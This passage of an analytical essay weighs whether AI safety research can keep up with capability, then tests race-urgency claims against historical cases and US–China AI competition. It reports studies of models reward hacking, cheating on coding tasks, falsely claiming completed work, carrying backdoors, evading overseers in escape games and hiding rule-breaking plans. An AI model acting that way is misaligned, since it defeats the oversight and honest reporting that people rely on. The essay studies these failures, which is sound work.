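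A careful method can be too slow in two ways. It can delay a product, which shrinks the developer's lead. The method itself can also take so long to develop that it is never ready for the systems where it is most needed, leaving the developer with the delay but little protection.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known reason to expect carefully engineered methods to lose comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. General methods also won in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.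 Sutton argued that building in knowledge helps at first, but that progress then levels off and the work takes time away from general methods.

The essay is about capability and does not discuss safety, but its lesson counts against safety methods that need more human effort as the system grows, such as writing rules by hand for every situation or trying to trace by hand what each part of a network does. Developers replace their best models every few months, so this kind of work may be out of date before anyone finishes it.

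Long testing, staged release and small steps in capability are less likely to fall behind as AI systems grow more capable, because they are decisions about when to train or release a model, and a developer can make them however it built the model. Some safety methods, such as training on feedback or using AI systems to check other AI systems, also improve with more compute, so anyone who accepts Sutton's argument should expect them to do well.

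But his examples had a reliable score to improve, which safety research often lacks. A chess program wins or loses, while safety researchers may have only an indirect score, such as whether an answer looks honest to the person grading it. More computing power can then produce a model that is better at looking honest without being more honest.

### Does safety get harder as models grow?

Whether safety-oriented methods keep up may depend on the kind of failure. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring each kind separately. In its framework, the work needed to hold a model at a fixed level of safety is *aN*ᵅ, where *N* is the model's capability and researchers estimate *a* and α for each kind of failure. If a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to *N*, it grows faster than the work when α is below 1, but safety falls behind when α is above 1.

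Canale tried this on a family of open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range. If size stands for capability, the estimates imply the following:

| Property | Estimated α | Work at the largest size, compared with the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Stated dispositions (what the model says it would do) | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.89 | 83 times |

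All three figures are below 144, which is good news. But Canale considers the sycophancy result undetermined, and the slopes for the other two properties rose towards 1 among the largest models. The study is also a pilot by one person on models well below the frontier.

The same study planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Safety training removed it quickly when the trainer knew the trigger, but otherwise the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. Larger budgets may not help much if nobody knows what to train against.

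### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback is the clearest case of a safety method that scaled. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model until its answers score well with the reward model.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of its behavior. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed later that year. The method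 spread because it made products better, so even a developer in a hurry had good reason to use it.

Learning from human feedback also fits Sutton's lesson, because people supply judgements and the model learns from them. But the judgements are a bottleneck. Meta's Llama 2-Chat needed more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that human labels are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so the labels can lag behind the model being trained. AI systems can supply the judgements instead, but models can learn to exploit an AI judge's mistakes.

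People can reward only what they can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, argues that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. It cites tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. In a similar result, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. These tests are deliberately extreme, and people can still catch most such behaviour. In a more ordinary case, the few users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before release seemed to like it.

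### Can weaker systems oversee stronger ones?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly. One plan is to have a trusted AI system check a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to subvert the oversight. They measured how skill at each role rises with general ability, as rated on Arena. They then calculated the Guard's chance of success when the final Houdini is rated 400 points above the first Guard, using the best number of intermediate steps.

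| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in debate would be right half the time, so oversight at this gap was close to useless in that game, even though the result looks much better than the others. In the other three games, oversight usually failed.

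A gap of 400 points is very large, however. By the usual formula, it gives the stronger player odds of ten to one. At the pace of American progress on Arena up to March 2026, developers would take almost four and a half years to cover that distance, though they could do it much sooner if AI speeds up AI research. Oversight is generally more likely to succeed when the gap is smaller, which is a reason to increase capability in small steps and to have a trusted overseer ready before each one.

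Splitting the capability gap into steps does not always help, because every step has to succeed. Four steps with a 90% chance each give only a 66% chance overall. Engels and colleagues found that more steps help when Guards (the overseers) improve faster than Houdinis (the models trying to evade them), as they did in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster, but mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Stronger models were no better at hiding those working backdoors.

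The paper also gives a formula for how long control would last if each round of oversight carried the same risk of permanent failure. At 10% a round, the chance of still being in control falls to half after six to seven rounds. That takes about 20 months with a new round every three months, and about 40 with one every six months. Slower development would therefore delay a failure even if oversight never improved, but only better oversight would reduce the risk in each round.

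These are simplified games between models that researchers told to misbehave, and the results for several steps are calculations. A real system might be worse or far better at deception than the Houdinis.

Later experiments on debate have had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model propose answers to coding and logic problems, another copy of it criticise them, and a weaker model judge whether the answers were right. In three of five pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points out of 100 in the main tests. It made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it.

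Those three pairings had the most capable models, which suggests that this kind of oversight might improve as AI does. But five pairings are too few to establish a trend, and the problems all had answers that a computer could check. A single critique also gave most of the benefit, so it may work nearly as well as a full debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped human judges more than AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, and about half the judges were led to start with a mistaken belief. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, did not help them. When groups of people combined their judgments using weighted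 votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges showed no such consistent gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. If debate works best with human judges, it will be hard to apply to the huge amount of work AI systems produce. Even with a debate to help them, individual people were wrong more than 40% of the time.

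Debate can also be part of training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another experiment, models trained through debate got better at mathematics but also learned to fool the judge.

These oversight protocols are designed for AI systems that exceed human judgement. As of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Companies may use some of them privately.

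### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Their most ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer a whole network so that people could check it for hidden aims.

Tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer has proved very hard to scale. A method Anthropic published for this in 2025 gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and each explanation took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words. An AI agent that works all day produces far more text than anyone could study this way.

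Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from full reverse engineering the same year. It had tested sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler features, on recognising harmful requests. The autoencoders did worse than a simple probe, which learns one pattern of activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The team decided to judge its methods by whether they helped with real safety problems, and to accept a partial understanding of its models.

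Partial understanding is already useful. The probe in Anthropic's newer jailbreak filters is one reason they need so little computing power. Interpretability can also help auditors determine whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, which they cannot tell from behaviour alone. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more in some cases.

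Bowkis and colleagues expect safety assessments in the near future to rely mainly on experiments with a model's behaviour, supplemented by evidence about its internal activity. This role for interpretability seems realistic, because researchers can use a probe to find a pattern they have learned to look for, but not finding it doesn't show that the model has no other dangerous tendency.

### Proofs and systems that are safe by design

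Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than testing because it uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. The main drawback is the labor it requires. Researchers verified seL4, a small operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, in 2009, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years.

Neural networks are even harder to verify. In an annual competition for tools that verify them, one of the largest networks was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while frontier models have at least hundreds of billions. The tools also had to check only a narrow property, that tiny changes to a given picture would not change the classifier's answer. No one has a mathematical definition of "does not deceive its user" that a tool could check in the same way.

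Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), tries to avoid having to verify the network itself. Under its original design, people and AI systems would together write a mathematical model of one part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen there. A powerful AI would then propose a plan with a proof that it meets the specification. A simple program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof and block any plan whose proof failed.

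This design fits Sutton's lesson better than it may seem, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A much stronger system can write most of the mathematics, and a weak, trusted program can check its work. But the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world it relies on. Engineers can model an electricity grid using known physics, but nobody can write an equally reliable model of the people a general assistant deals with.

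Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, founded in 2025, is pursuing another design, called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely explanations and predictions are to be true. Developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's next action if it estimates that the action is too likely to cause harm. The 2025 paper that proposed the design set out a research plan but did not present a trained system of frontier size.

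To be a good guardrail, Scientist AI would have to predict the consequences of an agent's actions about as well as the agent can. Otherwise, it would have the same difficulty as the Guards in Engels's games. Reaching that level would probably take a lot of compute, and most of the world's AI compute belongs to companies that want to sell agents. So safe-by-design programmes are the careful methods most at risk of arriving too late. They could still be ready in time for particular uses, such as running a power grid.

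### Can AI do the safety research?

Safety research would have a better chance of keeping up if the AI systems that speed up capability research could also speed up safety research. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an early trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on feedback from a weak one. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers had scored 0.23 after seven days. The copies of Claude scored 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

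Their best method then produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's full-scale training systems. Anthropic thinks the trial may have been too simple, but it also thinks automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader experiment covering ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the literature and proposed ways to train it out of a small open-weight model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training. The automated researchers saw how it scored, shared the result and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules barred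 them from copying a stronger model's behaviour or using the test questions, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

All ten failures became less common. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, according to Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. The improvements carried over to tests that the AI researchers had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

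Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the AI, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. But an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human one $150, so a laboratory could afford many more AI attempts.

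The test most relevant to future systems used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

The result is striking, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. It was also only slightly weaker than its student. The two models are 2 points apart on Epoch's index, less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the large capability gaps at which Engels's Guards lost.

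If results like these hold up, safety work could speed up along with capabilities, because each new model would be a better safety researcher than the last. Laboratories would depend less on a small number of human specialists, and they would have less reason to skip safety research for being too slow. They would still have to give the models enough compute, and leave enough time to use the findings before the next training run.

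### What automated research leaves out

All ten failures in the August experiment already had good tests. An automated researcher has nothing to improve if a failure is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, training models to predict which failures the next generation will have.

Slow experiments are another obstacle. Some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. A half-hour experiment on a small model would not reproduce the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, for example. If each attempt took three days, five AI researchers would need about three months to make the 150 attempts they can now make in two days. More computers would let them try more ideas at once, but they would still have to wait three days for results before using them to plan the next round. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment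 may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

AI systems doing research also cheat sometimes. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by luck, but in a few it disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning. However, OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor.

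Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could go badly wrong even if no AI ever cheated. In their view, the hardest part of alignment is judging what all the experiments mean, and there are no known answers to check those judgements against. For example, someone has to decide whether a good score on an honesty test implies that a much stronger model will be honest when the stakes are real. If people are bad at such judgements, AI systems trained on their approval will be bad at them too, and will make mistakes that people find convincing.

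A particular worry is how to combine evidence from many studies. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each would have missed a dangerous model half the time. The chance that all ten would miss it is about one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but could be as high as one in two if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Copies of one AI model are likely to share assumptions, so a huge volume of automated research may contain much less independent evidence than it seems to.

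Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity overturned the idea. That error did little damage before physicists corrected it, but a laboratory that wrongly concludes that a very powerful AI system is safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

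This is a strong objection to handing alignment over to AI entirely, but a weaker one to using AI for the measurable part. If AI systems take over routine fixes, human researchers have more time for the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. But a company under pressure may treat improved scores as the whole job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes an "oversight gap" between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could shrink the gap by providing better monitoring tools, or widen it by producing more work than anyone can understand.

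### What extra time would buy

How much a slower pace would improve safety depends on what researchers could learn in the extra time. Amodei argues that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He points out that models have changed since 2023 and can now act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. Gan's model also assumes a large benefit from a year of safety research.

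The experiments on automated research give Amodei's view some support. A single study reduced ten known failures within days, and a year would allow time for the slower experiments on long-running agents that half-hour tests cannot replace. A year might also be long enough to find out whether debate works outside the laboratory, but probably not to verify a frontier model mathematically.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is more pessimistic. He has put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. If Anthropic led the field by three months, he would still expect a risk of perhaps 20%. He thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, but he gives no figure and does not expect such a lead.

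These are one person's judgements, not results from a model that others can check. But they suggest that small amounts of extra time may improve safety only modestly. No American laboratory is anywhere near two years ahead of the others, so none could gain that much time by giving up its lead.

Greenblatt also doubts that lessons from current models will carry over. If AI research becomes fully automated, systems could make many years of progress in one year and end up working very differently. Extra time now would then be worth less than extra time later, when the dangerous systems exist and researchers can study them. This resembles Aschenbrenner's case for building a lead and using it to slow down at the critical moment. That plan works only if the leader recognises the moment and is willing to slow down.

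In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, announced that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed soon enough to prevent a catastrophe. It shifted its main effort to policy and public communication, hoping to get governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

MIRI reached this view before AI systems could do useful alignment research, so the 2026 results are a reason to be somewhat more hopeful than MIRI was. However, those results come from known failures and mostly small models, while MIRI is concerned with superintelligence. If MIRI is right, a few extra weeks of testing would not make a superintelligent system safe. But that would be a reason to stop for much longer, since going faster would leave even less time for research that is already late.

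## How can a claim of urgency be checked?

Past races suggest that the fear of losing can be reasonable at the start and persist after the evidence no longer supports it. Asking how far away the rival is, what a delay would sacrifice, and what evidence would change the speaker's mind helps to check a claim of urgency. Mike Johnson's claim that a moratorium would lose America's edge to China is right about a long American halt, but it doesn't apply to a few weeks of testing. Avi Parrack's claim that the drawbacks of pacing are tolerable holds up better, although his own figures imply that pacing would slow development more than he suggests.

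### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms could split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Germany also had some of the world's best physicists and a strong chemical industry, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. The German army did start a research programme that autumn.

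In 1942 the German army decided that an atomic bomb was unlikely to affect the war and gave up control of the work, which continued on a small scale. The Allies didn't know this, so the Manhattan Project, America's bomb programme, grew mostly after Germany had effectively stopped competing.

In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied intelligence mission Alsos, learned from papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic bomb and no prospect of one soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project the next month because his reason for working on it, the threat of a German bomb, was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

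Continuing may have been justified, since the United States was still fighting Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. But the project had started for a different reason, and few of the scientists asked whether these new reasons were good enough. By then the project had cost close to $2 billion, so its managers also had a strong interest in producing a weapon.

### The missile gap

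In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, a difference known as the "missile gap".

| When American intelligence made the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
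| August 1958 | About 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |
| Historians' later figure for 1961 | About 4 |

The missile gap favoured the United States. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the country had dozens of intercontinental missiles and 96 missiles on submarines.

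The early estimates were guesses about what Soviet factories could build. U-2 spy planes had found no mass deployment, but they had photographed too little of the country to rule one out. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he could not publish his evidence without revealing the secret flights. In August 1960, the first successful spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, and the estimates fell sharply within about a year.

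Several parties had reason to exaggerate the missile gap. The Air Force wanted more missiles and gave the highest estimate of the Soviet force in 1960, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his presidential campaign. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages, which helped the Americans who wanted to build more. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though the gap had vanished, and the Soviet Union built a huge force of its own.

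### British radar

Britain's fear of German bombers was better founded. In March 1935 Hitler told British ministers that his air force had caught up with theirs. This was untrue, but Germany was rearming quickly and openly. A few weeks earlier, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins had used reflected radio waves to detect a bomber about eight miles away. The government began building a chain of radar stations along the coast, and around 20 were working when war began in September 1939. In the summer of 1940, the stations gave British fighters enough warning to meet German raids.

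Watson-Watt deliberately used fairly crude technology, arguing that the forces should get the third-best design because the second best would come too late and the best would never come. But the air force still ran tests. In 1936, before most of the radar stations existed, it began practising how to guide fighters using the kind of information they would supply. Even so, three days into the war a false alarm led British pilots to shoot down two British planes, killing one man.

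Britain's haste in building radar made sense because delay would have left its cities exposed to an enemy whose aircraft it could roughly count. A faulty radar station was much less dangerous than a faulty AI system that can copy itself or attack other computers. Hitler exaggerated the danger from Germany, but it was real, so proof that someone has exaggerated a race does not show there is no race.

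### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. A government that believes its rival is racing has less reason to cooperate and more reason to hurry. The rival then sees it hurrying and concludes that the race is real. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to superintelligence, but that American talk of such a race could help start one. Chan likewise told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

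David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, interviewed in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), think a belief that the winner takes everything makes countries less predictable, because each reacts to its own fears about the future. They want the United States to pay more attention to avoiding conflict in the meantime.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a two-player race in which the players weigh the advantage of winning against the harm from losing control. In the model, as the winner's advantage grows, an agreement is rational in fewer situations. Slogans such as Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" imply that this advantage is as large as possible, so leaders who believe them will see less point in negotiating.

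Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines how race talk becomes an argument against safety rules. He calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should win first and tidy up later. It needs three assumptions:

- Extra speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down substantially.
- The lead is worth more to national security than the safety given up for it.

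Abiri rejects all three. He argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But percentage gaps of this size can still amount to a lead of several months. A supporter of racing could also reply that if leads fade quickly, a country has to keep racing to stay ahead.

His evidence that good rules can help developers is also indirect. For example, he cites a study in which funding rose by 15% for financial technology companies that joined a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out products under a regulator's supervision. This shows that supervision doesn't always deter investors, but not how long a safety test delays the release of a frontier model.

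Abiri's argument about security is stronger. A country that removes safeguards to beat its rival may make it easier for that rival, or a terrorist group, to use the country's own AI systems against it. If both countries do this, both become less safe, which is what "mutually assured" refers to in his title.

### The danger of denying a real race

Forecasters can also underestimate a rival's progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, nearly four years earlier than that.

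A similar surprise is possible in AI, so Anthropic's warnings about China catching up deserve attention. Beijing's aims could change, perhaps in secret, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 finding needs regular checking.

But taking a rival seriously doesn't require believing every claim about it. According to Lawfare, every public-facing AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register with the government before launch, and more than 700 generative models had done so by the end of 2025. This contradicts the common American description of China as racing without restrictions. The checks include political censorship, so they aren't evidence that Chinese laboratories test carefully for misalignment, but they show that a country can require review before release and still have a fast-moving AI industry.

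### Who gains from each claim?

Companies that want lighter rules benefit from fear of China. In 2025, when the American government asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri thinks the case for deregulation persists because it also suits politicians, who prefer a simple story.

Leading companies can also benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but notes that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Rules that require every laboratory to do the testing Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than Anthropic. Trump was suspicious too, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Half a century earlier, the economist George Stigler had argued that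 industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

Campaigners and researchers have interests too. Alarming claims attract donations and attention, and evaluators such as METR would gain access and influence if companies had to let them in. Karpf also worries that evaluators who work inside a laboratory will want jobs there and so have a reason to play down what they find.

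Chinese officials and commentators describe the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. In Qi's article for the Global Times, the trade researcher Li Yong called them a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Asked about the calls, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering". The Chinese government has its own reason to dismiss the safety case, because Amodei also asked for tighter controls on the chips that Chinese laboratories want. But that request does make it harder for outsiders to tell how much of his proposal is about safety and how much is about staying ahead.

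These motives affect only how much weight to give the speaker's word; they don't show that a claim is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is close, and an official who benefits from alarm would give a warning 90% of the time if the rival were close and 80% of the time if it were not. The warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 53%. If the official would give a warning only 20% of the time when the rival was not close, the same warning should raise the estimate to 82%.

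Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. In February 1961 Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, which embarrassed Kennedy because he had campaigned on the claim that there was one. Evidence that others can inspect, such as a satellite photograph of an empty launch site, is better still because its value doesn't depend on who presents it.

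### Six checks

These questions apply to a claim that developers must hurry, and with small changes to a claim that they must slow down:

1. Who is the rival, and how large is the lead on a stated measure?
2. How many weeks would the careful method take?
3. What harm would those weeks prevent?
4. What evidence would end the urgency?
5. Could money or parallel work save the time instead?
6. Who bears the risk if the speaker is wrong?

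A claim can pass some of these checks and fail others. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks put a number on the United States' lead, arguing that "every month counts" because the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China". On his figures, a month is 11% to 17% of the lead. That is a good reason not to waste a month, but someone still has to compare losing that much of the lead with the harm a month of testing would prevent.

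An estimate of the lead should measure what each side has achieved and can do. Qian finds that Americans who worry about China often mistake its ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the general pattern. Analysts made a similar mistake in the 1950s when they treated the number of missiles Soviet factories could build as a forecast of the number they would build.

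The question about ending the urgency may be the most important, because both the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up continued after the original fear had gone. It is also hard to answer in AI, because, as Qian argues, how far ahead the United States *should* be is partly a psychological question that better benchmarks alone won't settle. Still, a government could at least commit in advance, for example, to requiring longer tests whenever independent estimates put the lead above a certain number of months.

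People who want to slow down can make a similar commitment. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They suggest defining in advance the point at which automated AI research would become severely dangerous, and giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research after that point. Until then, they favour measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small and would not put more cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage.

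### Johnson's claim that a moratorium would lose the edge to China

Johnson named China as the rival, saying on CNN that it "will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. But he gave no figure for the lead or length for the moratorium, either in that interview or in his comments to reporters two days later.

The length of a pause makes a big difference. A permanent American moratorium would very probably lose a lead of about seven months, as Johnson fears, but a six-week halt would use up only about a fifth of it.

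Most safety rules would slow a developer much less than a halt would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety legislation would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. An American developer that could train a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, which implies that the lead would shrink by about three days. This excludes any weeks spent waiting for test results, which could easily reduce the lead more than the added training cost does.

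The blog also notes that most people who want a pause want other countries to join it. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, mainly asks for an international treaty that China would sign. Johnson's objection applies to that proposal only if China refuses to sign or cheats.

Johnson did accept that a delay could prevent harm. He spoke of balancing national security against "making sure the models are safe", and Reuters reports that he favoured independent auditors and transparency. Auditors can do much of their work while development continues, so his support for them fits well with doing safety work in parallel instead of delaying.

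It is less clear what would change Johnson's mind about speed. In March 2026, before the summer's AI attacks, he said Congress must "move at the speed that victory demands", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. In September he still opposed a moratorium, and he did not say how large a lead or what kind of accident would justify one.

Johnson also told reporters that AI companies should slow down if they want to. But if all the leading American companies did so, China would gain as much as if Congress had ordered it. He could reply that companies can speed up again faster than Congress can repeal a law. That would be a good argument for a law with an expiry date, but it wouldn't support the claim that slowing down itself gives China the lead.

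If he is wrong, many of the people at risk have no say in the decision. American families would suffer from a Chinese victory, as he warned, but an AI accident could also harm them, as well as people in countries that are not racing.

### Forethought's claim that pacing is affordable

Parrack, writing for Forethought, also names China as the rival, but he gives a measured compute lead of about nine to one between the countries and 3.5 to one between individual laboratories.

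The choice of measure also matters. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are irrelevant because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. It judges that China had enough for training runs of about 100,000 chips, and possibly for several times that. But if past trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to supply. Parrack's figure of 3.5 to one partly answers the objection to national totals, since it compares single laboratories.

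Parrack suggests that the United States may lose "little to no speed overall" by pacing. This is the weakest part of his case. One of his options is for the United States to use twice as much compute for research as China does and put the rest into safety and security. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, twice the compute would make it about 1.4 times as fast. The American lead would still grow, but research would run at about three-quarters of its full speed, so a laboratory would need a year to do what it could otherwise do in about nine months.

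Avoiding accidents could recover some of that time. OpenAI lost roughly three and a half to seven weeks to pauses in 2026, so a slower pace that prevented them all would recover between a quarter and a little over half of the 13 weeks. Pacing on this scale therefore seems feasible despite competition with China, as Parrack says, but developers would still lose some time.

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety, so his conclusion depends on other people's evidence that researchers would use the time gained by a delay well. He adds that laboratories could also use that time to protect their models from theft.

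Parrack is clearer than Johnson about what could prove him wrong. He considers what would happen if export controls failed, if China pooled its compute and the United States could not, or if the United States lost its lead by accident. Outsiders can watch for the first two by tracking chip sales and data centre construction, although smuggling and secret projects would make both harder to see. If either happened and the United States noticed in time, it could raise its research spending again.

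Pacing would at first mostly hurt American AI companies, by slowing their progress and perhaps reducing their revenue. If Parrack turned out to be wrong about China, it would also hurt everyone who depends on American military power. But outsiders also bear some of the risk of not pacing, as OpenAI's accidents showed.

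## Should a developer hold back when its rivals do not?

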